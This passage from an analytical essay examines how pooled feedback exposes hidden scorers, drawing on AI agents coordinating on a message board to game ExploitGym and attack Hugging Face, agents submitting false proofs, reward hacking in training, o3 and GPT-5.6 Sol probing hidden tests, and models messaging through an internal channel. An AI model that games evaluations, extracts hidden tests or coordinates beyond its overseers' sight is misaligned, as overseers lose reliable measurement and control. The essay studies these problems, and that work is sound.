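Wijk and colleagues think the board reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A lone agent would have stopped running once it submitted, so it couldn't have seen what the scorer did next. And if it had tried an experiment that destroyed its own task, it couldn't have used the lesson to complete that task.

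The formula for how long a secret lasts divides by the number of parties, which understates this advantage. A lone agent would have learned nothing from these probes, however long it ran, because one agent had to submit and another had to stay behind to read the message.

The argument is weaker for other milestones, such as building tools that many agents then used, because a single agent with enough time might have built them too. Wijk and colleagues concede that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult these steps were. They also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

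### The check that apparently never ran

Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags. Another later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that the method worked. The agents could now produce the correct flag for any task, including the impossible ones.

They didn't think this was enough. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any flaw other than the intended one, and the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym. From this they concluded that a second AI model would read each transcript to see how the agent had obtained its flag. They called the scorer "strict causal".

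As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never ran such a check. Any agent could have passed by submitting the flag that the agents had worked out on the board. If that is right, the agents knew all they needed within hours and then spent days trying to defeat a nonexistent check. That effort made up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face.

Because of the same mistake, an agent that had seen its flag before completing the task called itself "poisoned". It expected the imaginary reader to find the flag in its transcript. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags, even though the flags would have let them pass. Recruiters used the same belief to persuade "poisoned" agents that they had nothing to lose, so some may have given up a pass they could easily have had.

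By July 13 the agents had found no general way past the scorer they imagined, though they might have found one with more time. Early on July 12 a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the board ended their runs, and many of these agents probably hadn't submitted yet. Wijk and colleagues didn't carefully examine the final submissions, so a few agents may have used the simple method and passed without reporting it on the board.

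### How a pool keeps a mistake alive

A large pool corrects errors only if its members make them independently. If five people each have a 20% chance of misreading a rule, and each reads it separately, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five rely on one person's reading, they will be wrong 20% of the time, and adding more people who rely on it won't help.

The agents were much closer to the second case. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of the same model, and they drew on the same instructions and paper. They also inherited conclusions from one another. When the founder handed over its work, it told the newcomer that the scorer was strict, and the newcomer organized hundreds of agents on that basis. An agent that joined later would have found a lot of work based on the assumption that the check existed, and could easily have mistaken that work for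 evidence of the check.

The agents on the board did drop other mistaken ideas. Some thought that a memory shortage caused their computing environments to restart, until others reported restarts without a shortage. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and the others rejected its theory soon after the prediction failed. A later forecast did more damage, because agents rushed their plans to prepare for a wave that didn't arrive. But in each case the agents could see directly whether a restart had happened.

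They had no such evidence about the transcript check. A single agent known to have submitted the flag and passed would have cast serious doubt on it, but nobody on the board had that result, and more messages couldn't make up for its absence. The organizers of the probes hoped to learn whether an agent had passed or failed, but the one probe that clearly succeeded revealed only part of a command.

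In a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. They could communicate openly and see which proofs passed, because each accepted proof appeared in a shared library. Their instructions warned that the organizers would detect any attempt to get around the automatic checker and give it no credit. After 57 minutes, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a weakness in the checker. Others saw its false proofs in the library and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

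This was one run with a different model and a scorer that was easier to fool, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to the visible results alone. Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the scorer's weakness, and 24 objected to its use or reported it. The other 14 were enough to use up all the remaining problems.

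## AI training as pooled feedback on a hidden scorer

Reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for high-scoring attempts, pools feedback without a separate intermediary. The developer runs many copies of the model at once and uses all their results to adjust a single set of *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Every copy in the next round runs on the adjusted weights, so it starts with whatever the model learned from earlier attempts. Unlike the agents on OpenAI's message board, the copies don't have to find one another, write down what they know, or decide whether to trust what others have written.

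### One update step

Suppose a developer is training a model to write programs. A scorer runs hidden tests on each program and gives it 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The model makes 64 attempts at one problem. Eight of the programs return a default value when they receive faulty data. The other 56 stop with an error message, which most users would prefer because it alerts them to the fault. But the hidden tests happen to favor default values, so six of the eight programs that return them pass (75%), compared with 28 of the other 56 (50%).

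The average reward is 34/64, or 0.53. A common kind of update compares each attempt with this average and changes the weights a little:

change in weights = step size × average of [(reward − average reward) × direction]

The "direction" is the change that would make that attempt more likely. Each passing attempt has a weight of +0.47, and each failing one has a weight of −0.53. The weights average +0.22 for the eight attempts with a default value and −0.03 for the other 56, so the update makes default values slightly more likely. This happens without the model having seen the tests and without anyone having to notice that default values matter.

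The size of this push depends on how often the model already does the thing that scores well. If it has only two options and chooses the first with probability p, the push is proportional to

p(1 − p) × difference in pass rates

p(1 − p) is 0.11 when the model returns a default value in one attempt in eight, but about 0.001 when it does so in one attempt in 1,000, so the push from training is about 110 times weaker. If the model never returns a default value, it can't learn that the scorer would reward one.

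### How long a hidden scorer might last

The formula M/(nq) roughly estimates how long a secret lasts. Suppose the model needs M = 1 million results to game the scorer reliably. The developer scores n = 16,384 attempts in each step, 64 at each of 256 problems, and completes q = 6 steps an hour. The secret then lasts about ten hours.

A programmer who kept records would need far fewer results. If she already suspected that default values mattered, about 55 attempts of each kind would probably confirm it. At one attempt an hour, that would take her less than five days. In this example, training uses about 9,000 times as many results but finishes in a tenth of the time.

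Doubling the number of attempts per step wouldn't halve the ten hours. All the attempts in a step come from the same weights, so the result of one can't influence the others, as with loan applications sent on the same day.

Agents can get around this limit if they communicate while they work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that OpenAI's models passed messages through an internal software system for over two months before the company noticed. OpenAI then closed the channel and continued training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has asked for independent investigations of such incidents that would also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior.

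### Goblins and repeated criticisms

Training can also uncover criteria that the developer doesn't know it has set. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's account of OpenAI's explanation, the company had built a scoring model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures. Nobody had written this criterion down, so no employee could have leaked it. Models trained with the scorer mentioned the creatures more often, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models.

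*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that exploited two weaknesses in its reward, one after the other. The researchers were training it to criticize answers, and at first they rewarded it for recall, the share of a human reviewer's criticisms that it also made. If the reviewer made four criticisms, a model that makes 40 will probably match more of them than a model that makes four, and recall doesn't penalize the extra ones. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its results on separate benchmarks got worse.

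The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalizes criticisms the reviewer didn't make. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. The reward for its criticisms rose while the reward for its final judgments fell, so the researchers told the scorer to check for repetition first. The model could learn both tricks without seeing the scoring rule because each one raised its reward.

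A developer may miss such a trick if it watches only the training score. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes two reasoning tasks where training accuracy rose sharply while accuracy on a separate test stalled or fluctuated. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't always help, because a model can exploit a loophole while writing a plausible argument that hides it.

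### Metrics that only choose, or only record

A developer can keep a hidden metric out of the reward and use it only to choose among finished models. It can also record the metric and do nothing with it. These uses differ greatly in how much they can give away:

| Use of the metric | What the results decide | Most that the results can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward in training | How each step changes the weights | 16,384 bits in a step of 16,384 attempts |
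| Choice among 32 finished models | Which model the developer keeps | 5 bits per choice |
| Record only | Nothing | 0 bits |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. A choice among k models conveys at most log₂ k bits, which is 5 bits for k = 32. It conveys less if one model is the clear favorite. If that model has a 90% chance of winning and the other 31 split the remaining 10% equally, the choice conveys only about one bit on average.

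Suppose that, without any selection, one finished model in 1,000 would game the metric. The chance that at least one of 32 models does so is at most 3.2%, so picking the highest scorer can't raise the risk above that. But if the developer trains 32 new variants from the winner and chooses again, the limit rises by another factor of 32 and exceeds 100%. Each choice among 32 models can convey up to five bits of information, so two choices can convey ten bits, enough to single out one possibility in 1,024, and 20 choices can convey 100 bits.

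This limit applies only to the choice itself. If engineers also use all 32 scores to change the next round of training, much more information about the metric can reach the resulting models.

If developers never act on a metric, results can't leak information about it, but the metric can't help improve the model. Developers may find it hard to avoid acting on it. If a bad reading leads them to restart training, the decision to restart or continue conveys up to one bit of information about the metric. If they start penalizing every attempt that a cheating monitor flags, the monitor becomes part of the scorer, and training can uncover its weaknesses too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that this could teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

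### Meta's 27 private variants

When an outside organization measures AI models, a developer can act as an intermediary for its own models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and the votes are turned into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The hidden criterion is the voters' taste, which the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, doesn't set and can't fully describe.

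*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers tested many variants of a model in private and published the rating of only the one they released. The paper found 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. A choice among 27 variants conveys at most 4.8 bits of information, but a developer that sees every variant's rating can learn much more. It can also design each variant to test a different change.

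Private testing also lets a developer benefit from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference in their ratings was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy ratings still gains from the noise.

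The size of this gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues report that in simulations the best of ten variants scored about 100 points above the average, but elsewhere they give about 50 points for the best of 20. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because adding variants never lowers the expected best score. LMArena says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

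New votes also shrink the part of a variant's rating that came from luck. If a variant wins after 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 more, only about half of that part remains. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

A variant that really suits the voters keeps its advantage as more votes come in. LMArena sees that as a benefit, since the leaderboard helps developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues see a danger of overfitting, because a model can appeal to these voters without being better for other purposes. Willison complained that LMArena's first replies avoided this issue, arguing that letting companies choose the best of dozens of variants encourages them to game the leaderboard.

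Developers also receive many of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. ArenaHard scores correlate closely with the leaderboard's ratings, but that correlation could weaken once developers train for the test.

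Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena's leaderboard, and LMArena was defending that leaderboard. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

A company that supplies training data or practice tasks to several AI developers could pool feedback across them. If it saw how each customer's models scored on a secret test, it could learn which tasks raise scores and sell that knowledge to its other customers, much as a coaching company does with examinees' reports.

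### Acting on beliefs about the scorer

Training can shape a model's habits even if the model has no representation of the scorer. But some models also reason about what the scorer rewards, which could help them with a new scorer.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether such beliefs change what a model does. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the scorer rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another version on documents saying the reverse. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model that read them in its instructions might suspect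 a test.

Each version then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts:

| Copy of o3 | Told that the scorer rewards finishing | Told that the scorer rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was much more responsive to what it believed the scorer would reward. Other tests make it less likely that it was simply more responsive to anything in the documents. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the researchers gave the scorer and other authorities conflicting preferences on harmless points of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and later copies favored the scorer's preferences more strongly. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and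 an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little during training.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model more willing to act on a belief about the scorer. The researchers supplied the beliefs, so the experiments don't measure how well a model forms them from results.

Models can sometimes read a scorer's code instead of having to infer how it works. In 2025 METR found that o3 engaged in reward hacking (exploiting the scorer or the setup instead of doing the task) in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. The rate was about 30% on another set, where o3 could read the entire scoring code. Seeing the code probably contributed to the higher rate, but METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder and that the model ran in a different software setup.

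A model may look for a weakness in its scorer even when none is visible. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from its environment as if they were stored there, although they were not. METR suspects that o3 learned this habit by cheating successfully during training.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found out more about a hidden scorer. METR (2026) reports that it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, so it had less need to infer it. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. When cheating counted as failure, METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours. When cheating counted as success, the estimate was more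 than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Do better models need fewer results?

More capable models might infer a hidden criterion from less feedback. A direct test would give weaker and stronger models the same hidden scorer and count how many results each needed before it could game the scorer. A brief search found no such test, so this step of the argument is an inference.

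The main reason to expect this is that a capable model has more prior knowledge. If it knows which scoring rules developers usually choose, it has fewer possibilities to rule out, as the consultant did by assuming that lenders prefer round numbers. But a wrong assumption can mislead the model, as happened to the agents in July.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) states that more capable agents are better at finding flaws in their reward. It adds that a model can exploit feedback even after training, because it can adapt to earlier results within the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions fit that description.

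Most experiments measure how often models cheat, which also depends on how willing they are to cheat and how easy it is. According to NIST, the US standards agency, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common tests that were impossible to pass honestly. More capable models generally cheated more. Rogero's survey calls the overall evidence mixed, because the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic study found an exception for Claude models and another study found one for GPT models.

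In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with tests the agents could run as often as they liked. A second, hidden set of tests checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden set, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

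The agents never received any results from the hidden tests, so the gap doesn't show that stronger models are worse at uncovering a hidden criterion. The gap also reflects both gaming and lack of skill. One agent clearly gamed the visible tests by writing a 2,900-line program that memorized their inputs, but another might pass each visible test and still be unable to make the parts work together.

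Zhao and colleagues also tested software that keeps the candidate with the best visible score. With the coding agent Codex, this method produced a larger gap than the two alternatives they tried. With OpenCode, a method that explored several branches at once produced the largest gap. Selecting on a visible score therefore doesn't always make gaming worse, but more attempts didn't reliably close the gap either.

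### Training compared with a coaching company

The coaching company's main advantage is the volume of its results, and training can yield far more. But the attempts may lack variety, because the same weights produce all of them. A thousand attempts that handle an error the same way reveal little about how the scorer would rate the alternatives, just as a preparer learns little from a thousand similar clients.

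**Planning** carries over less well. A coaching company can tell each examinee which questions to remember, but in basic reinforcement learning nobody decides what to try next, and attempts differ only by chance. A developer can still plan its variants, as on the leaderboard, and agents that communicate can divide the work among themselves.

Ordinary training discourages some deliberate probes. If an agent gives up its own result to send information to the others, its reward will be below average, so the next update will make that sacrifice less likely. Kaplan could pay an employee to take a test for the benefit of its clients, but the update described above rewards an attempt only for its own score. However, if an agent can submit several times within one attempt and only the final submission counts, it can use the earlier submissions to learn about the scorer and still earn the full reward.

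Shared weights let a model pool feedback without anyone having to remember or report it. Examinees forget questions, and clients may not mention an audit, but in training every scored attempt can contribute to the next update, and every new copy of the model inherits the result. Training also gives the developer no readable list of what the model has learned. When the owner of the GMAT seized ScoreTop's records, it could look for the people who had supplied questions, whereas a developer may be unable to tell from the weights which quirks of the scorer they reflect.

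The measurer's greatest advantage is control over the learner. A developer training its own model can record every attempt, stop the updates or change the scorer between steps. It can also restore an earlier copy of the weights, which erases everything the model has learned since. ETS couldn't make examinees forget its questions, and the IRS can't make preparers forget past audits.

The developer has to notice the problem before it can use this control, and it may mistake a rising score for progress. An outside measurer has much less control. LMArena can limit how many variants it tests and how much data it shares, but the developer keeps the weights and whatever it learned from earlier tests.

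## What measurers can do once feedback is pooled

A measurer whose criterion has partly leaked can keep the rest secret, publish the whole rule, or change the rule before anyone learns more. Theorists who have compared secrecy with publication in formal models reach different answers, mostly because they assume different things about what people know and how they act on it.

### When applicants guess the rule

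Ghalme and colleagues used their model of applicants who learn from one another's results to ask whether hiding a rule pays. The lender in the model expects gaming, so it designs a rule that still works when applicants know it exactly and respond to it. Then it keeps the rule secret anyway. The *price of opacity* measures what this secrecy costs:

price of opacity = error rate when applicants guess the rule − error rate when the rule is public

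If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

Suppose a lender wants to approve people who normally earn at least $50,000. Applicants can raise their apparent income by up to $5,000 by working extra hours before they apply, and they are willing to do this to get a loan. The lender therefore sets its cutoff at $55,000. If the cutoff is public, everyone who normally earns $50,000 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

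Now suppose the lender hides the cutoff and applicants think it is $54,900. Those who normally earn less do just enough extra work to reach $54,900, and the lender refuses them. Those who earn between $54,900 and $55,000 think they already qualify, so they do nothing and are refused too. The guess is wrong only for incomes in a $100 band, but the lender now refuses every qualified applicant in a $5,000 band. A guess that is $100 too high does much less harm, because it discourages only people who earn between $50,000 and $50,100, who think the cutoff is out of reach.

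Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose results change in this way the enlargement set. They prove that everyone in it would pass under the public rule and fails under the hidden one. If such a person is qualified, secrecy has caused a mistake, and if she isn't, secrecy has prevented one. But the unqualified people in the set are all people whom the public rule would have wrongly accepted, so their share can't exceed that rule's error rate. It follows that

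price of opacity ≥ share of applicants in the set − 2 × error rate of the public rule

If 10% of applicants are in the set and the public rule is wrong about 3% of all applicants, hiding the rule adds at least four percentage points of error.

In a simulation with one feature, applicants' guesses were almost perfect after about 30 examples. The price of opacity was still about 30 percentage points after 100 examples, and it hardly fell after that.

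Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each simulated applicant saw a random sample of other people's features and results, guessed the rule, and adjusted up to six features, such as card use and the amount requested. When applicants saw few examples, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the hidden rule refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have accepted. With 4,096 examples each, the increase in error was still about 4 points.

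Applicants could protect themselves by going further than their guess required. This closed most of the gap only when they had about 1,000 examples and put in extra effort equal to 10% of the most they were willing to make; an extra 1% wasn't enough. The applicants' behavior was simulated, and "qualified" meant that Prosper's risk model had given the request a good grade, not that the borrower repaid. The experiment shows how the mechanism works on realistic data, but not how much a real lender loses.

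These figures also depend on the lender expecting applicants to know its rule. If the lender knew how applicants would guess, it could design the rule for those guesses, and Ghalme and colleagues show that it could learn a good rule this way from enough data. They also construct a case where hiding the rule reduced the lender's errors, because applicants' wrong guesses happened to correct its mistakes.

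Pooling can help a lender that designed its rule for applicants who know what it rewards, since a consultant with several thousand past results brings applicants closer to that knowledge. It can hurt a lender that relied on secrecy to prevent gaming, because that lender's rule makes no allowance for informed applicants.

### Who gains from shared results

The lending platform Prosper once had a social network, which Ghalme and colleagues used to see what individual borrowers could have learned from their contacts. One borrower would have got her loan if she had changed nothing. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features, and lost the loan. Another could have qualified with little effort, but she had so few contacts that she thought it would take too much and didn't try.

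In the model by Bechavod and colleagues, groups put no effort into features they can't learn about from their own members. The measurer wants to raise people's true quality and has to use one rule for everybody. Even the rule that produces the largest total improvement can leave one group worse than before, because effort on one feature can affect other features, and these effects differ between groups.

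Bechavod and colleagues prove that all groups can improve if the same changes are about equally hard for each group, or if the features they know about hardly overlap. When the features hardly overlap, the measurer can adjust the part of the rule that one group sees without misdirecting the other. An intermediary that served both groups would give them the same information, but they would still differ in how hard each change is for them, so pooling alone wouldn't guarantee that both improve.

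Avasarala and colleagues found that unclear information can hurt the advantaged group more. In their model, people who treat a noisy hint about the rule as exact waste effort on features that hardly count. The advantaged group can change its features more easily, so it makes bigger changes and wastes more effort. In one of their numerical examples, the real rule has weights of 1 and 0.5. The advantaged group's net benefit is 0.21 higher than the other group's when the hints are exact, but 0.25 lower when each weight in the hint is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.

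A consultant who averaged 100 independent hints would reduce the noise to a tenth and put the group that adapts more easily ahead again, by 0.20. In this example, pooling would help both groups, but it would help that group more.

### Why the models disagree

Most of the results so far favor publication. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar conclusion about measurers that judge people year after year. Their applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the measurer's mistakes by a factor of about

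1 / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, that factor is 10. Even after the measurer has found the right rule, qualified applicants keep preparing for earlier rules for about ten rounds, and the measurer keeps misjudging them. Applicants who misunderstand the rule also change their features for no benefit, which makes it harder for the measurer to tell what they were like originally. But these are worst cases, in which applicants arrive in the most damaging order.

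*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) identifies cases where a measurer does better by leaving people uncertain about its rule. In its model, the measurer may shorten the list of rules that people consider possible, as long as the real one stays on it.

In one of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by 100, examinees' natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, and only those at 190 or above are qualified. Examinees are willing to cram for up to 100 extra points to pass. If the cutoff is public, the measurer's best choice is 200, but everyone who starts above 100 crams to reach it. The 45% who start between 100 and 190 pass despite being unqualified, so the measurer is right about only 55% of examinees.

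Now suppose the cutoff is still 200, but examinees think there is a 90% chance that it is 180 and a 10% chance that it is 200. Many who start below 180 cram to 180 and fail, because the last 20 points would take more effort than the extra 10% chance is worth. Those who start above 190 need fewer than ten more points, so they go on to 200 and pass, and the measurer makes no mistakes.

This success depends on a false belief, which a single result can correct. An examinee who scores 180 and fails knows the cutoff must be 200, and once she tells the others, the measurer is again right about only 55%.

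Secrecy can also stop working abruptly. Cohen and colleagues show that if people consider every cutoff in a range equally likely, nobody adapts as long as the range is at least as wide as the largest change they would be willing to make. Once the range is narrower, everyone within reach of its top end moves there. Suppose applicants know only that a lender's cutoff lies between $20,000 and $80,000, and would raise their income by at most $5,000. A consultant with 15 clients evenly spread over that range can narrow it to a width of $3,750 in one round. Because that is less than $5,000, applicants within reach of the top of the new range would all start gaming at once, though none had done so before.

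Whether to publish also depends on which mistakes the measurer most wants to avoid. For a cutoff on a single score, Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing it minimizes wrongful refusals. Revealing nothing leads to no more wrongful acceptances than publishing does, and sometimes to fewer. A scholarship fund mainly concerned with not rejecting good students therefore has more reason to publish than a licensing board mainly concerned with not passing bad surgeons.

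A measurer can also publish a list of possible rules and privately choose one. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), an employer announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but doesn't say which. Applicants in the model prepare for the worst case, so they make an effort only if it will get them through both versions. Applicants who are already good at both topics need little preparation, while the others may find it too much work.

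Hikri and Rosenfeld show that the right list of rules can make the employer more accurate than any single rule of the same simple type, even if nobody gamed that rule. A list that is too long puts off qualified people as well. Adding rules to a list never reduces the effort a qualified person needs to be sure of passing, so Hikri and Rosenfeld include a regulator that limits how vague the employer may be. If the employer used the same rule for every interview, the first few applicants could tell the rest which one it was. The employer would need to choose again for each applicant or interview them all at once.

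Opacity survives pooling best when the measurer draws the criteria at random each time. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict the questions. In their model, an employee divides his effort between two tasks and knows better than his employer which one he finds easier. The employer announces two pay rules and picks one at random after the employee has done the work.

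Suppose a hospital manager has ten units of effort to divide between shorter waiting times and cleaner wards. If each unit earns $1,000 on either task, he puts all ten into the easier one. If a coin toss decides which task earns $2,000 a unit and which earns nothing, putting all ten into one task earns him either $20,000 or nothing, while an even split earns $10,000 for certain. A manager who dislikes risk will split his effort roughly evenly.

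Ederer and colleagues find that some public rule does better than the random one if the employee has no private knowledge of which task is easier for him, if he isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't much need balanced effort. Even when none of these holds, the employer has to pay the employee more for the risk the random rule adds. They prove that the random rule does better in certain settings, for example when the employee only slightly prefers one task.

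Past results don't help anyone predict the next coin toss, but an intermediary could still weaken the scheme by spreading the risk. A company that ran 100 such hospitals, each with its own toss, could have all of them focus on waiting times. It would earn $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of only $100,000. The measurer can prevent this by using one toss for everyone.

The table sets out the main assumptions behind these results. The last column is an inference from how each model works.

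| Assumption | What favors the measurer | Effect of pooled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The measurer designed its rule for people who know it | Publishing | Makes secrecy less costly |
| People prepare for past rules | Publishing | Helps people notice a change sooner |
| A false belief keeps unqualified people from passing | Revealing little or nothing | Corrects the belief |
| People prepare for the worst rule on a public list | Publishing the list | Reveals the choice if the measurer keeps using it |
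| People dislike risk and know which task is easier for them | Drawing the rule at random | Predicts nothing, but may spread the risk |

### Replacing a rule before it leaks

A measurer that wants to keep its rule secret can replace the rule before an intermediary works it out. By the earlier formula, the measurer has M/(nq) periods to do so.

Suppose a lender offers short-term credit to small shops, each of which applies once a month (q = 1). A consultant with n = 1,000 shops as clients needs M = 12,000 results to game the lender's rule, so the rule lasts 12 months. The lender replaces it every nine months to be safe. If each new rule costs $300,000 to develop, the lender spends $400,000 a year.

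| Situation | Life of the secret | Replacement every | New rules a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shops, 12,000 results needed | 12 months | 9 months | 1.3 | $400,000 |
| 10,000 shops, 12,000 results needed | 1.2 months | 27 days | 13 | $4 million |
| 1,000 shops, 1,200 results needed | 1.2 months | 27 days | 13 | $4 million |
| 10,000 shops, 1,200 results needed | 3.7 days | 2.7 days | 133 | $40 million |

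For the consultant, having ten times as many clients has the same effect as needing a tenth as many results. If the lender didn't notice either change and kept to its nine-month schedule, the consultant would know the rule for 7.8 of every nine months.

Time, as well as money, limits how often the lender can replace its rule. If the loans run for six months, the lender can't find out in 27 days whether a new rule picks borrowers who repay. It could develop several rules in advance, but if they all came from the same past data, they would probably be similar. A consultant who already knew nine tenths of the next rule might need only about 1,200 results to learn the rest. A lender that saved money by making small changes could therefore cause the fall in M that it was trying to stay ahead of.

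As with the GRE's question pools, bringing back an old rule also helps the consultant, because he still has his records.

Frequent changes also hurt honest shops. The delay that Shao and colleagues describe leaves gamers with outdated knowledge, but it does the same to sound businesses that are trying to meet the lender's requirements.

### Delay, noise and several rules at once

The lender could also try to make the rule harder to learn. The next table shows what it would take for the rule to last 12 months again after the consultant's pool has grown from 1,000 shops to 10,000.

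| Remedy | What the lender would have to do |
|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back every result for 10.8 months |
| Noise | Reverse 34% of its decisions at random |
| Different rules for different shops | Use ten rules at once |
| Limits on intermediaries | Keep every pool to 1,000 shops |

**Delay** adds a fixed time to how long a secret lasts, whatever the size of the pool, so it matters most when the pool is large. Holding results back for two months would make a secret that lasts 12 months last a sixth longer, but one that lasts 3.7 days would then last more than two months. Delay works even better against someone who uses the results of each round of attempts to plan the next, because they have to wait after every round.

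But a shop that needs credit can't wait ten months for an answer. Delay suits cases where the result isn't urgent or where the measurer can reveal it gradually, as in Google's patented method for ranking pages. It doesn't protect test questions, because examinees see them before they get a score.

**Noise** makes every comparison weaker. If a lender reverses a share e of its decisions at random, any difference between the approval rates of two groups shrinks to 1 − 2e times its former size, and the number of results needed to detect it grows by a factor of about

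1 / (1 − 2e)²

Reversing 10% of decisions raises that number by about 56%, and reversing 34% raises it tenfold. Few lenders could tolerate that many wrong decisions, so noise can't hide the criteria for long as the pool grows. Choosing randomly between sensible rules, as in the model by Ederer and colleagues, is less wasteful because each result still depends on something the measurer cares about.

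**Giving different parties different rules** divides the consultant's evidence. If the lender assigns shops to ten rules at random, only about 1,000 of the consultant's 10,000 clients face each rule, so each rule lasts 12 months again. Developing ten rules every nine months still costs $4 million a year, the same as replacing a single rule every 27 days, but each shop faces a stable rule and the lender has time to test it.

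The consultant may not know which shops face which rule, and mixing their results would mislead him. The lender could also discover a leak if all the clients of one firm started satisfying the rule that applied to them. But two identical shops could get different answers on the same day, which would be hard to justify to the shop the lender refused. A test maker also has to show that scores from different versions mean the same thing.

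This lender can't give **less detailed feedback**, because it already answers only yes or no. A measurer that gives scores can round them, but rounding hinders individuals more than intermediaries. Suppose paying off a card raises a credit score by five points, and the bureau reports scores only to the nearest 50. Nine borrowers in ten will see no change and the tenth will see a jump of 50, so none of them can tell that the payment added five points.

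A consultant can average his clients' results. The average change is still five points, and the standard deviation is 15, so about 140 clients give him an estimate accurate to within about 2.5 points. Rounding slows him down somewhat, but it deprives the borrower who wanted to know whether to pay off her card of most of her guidance. Coarse results also make it harder for people to spot and challenge a measurer's errors.

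### Limiting the intermediaries

A measurer, or a legislature acting on its behalf, can try to reduce n by keeping pools small. It might forbid firms to combine clients' records or require clients to keep their results confidential. It might also limit how often each party can apply, which reduces q. In the example, splitting a consultancy with 10,000 clients into ten firms of 1,000 would restore the 12 months, but only if the firms didn't share what they learned.

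Such rules work best on firms that can be identified and penalized. They do little about informal pooling, such as the websites where examinees posted GRE questions or the message board that OpenAI's agents created. A ban could also drive pooling into private groups, where the measurer would find it harder to notice.

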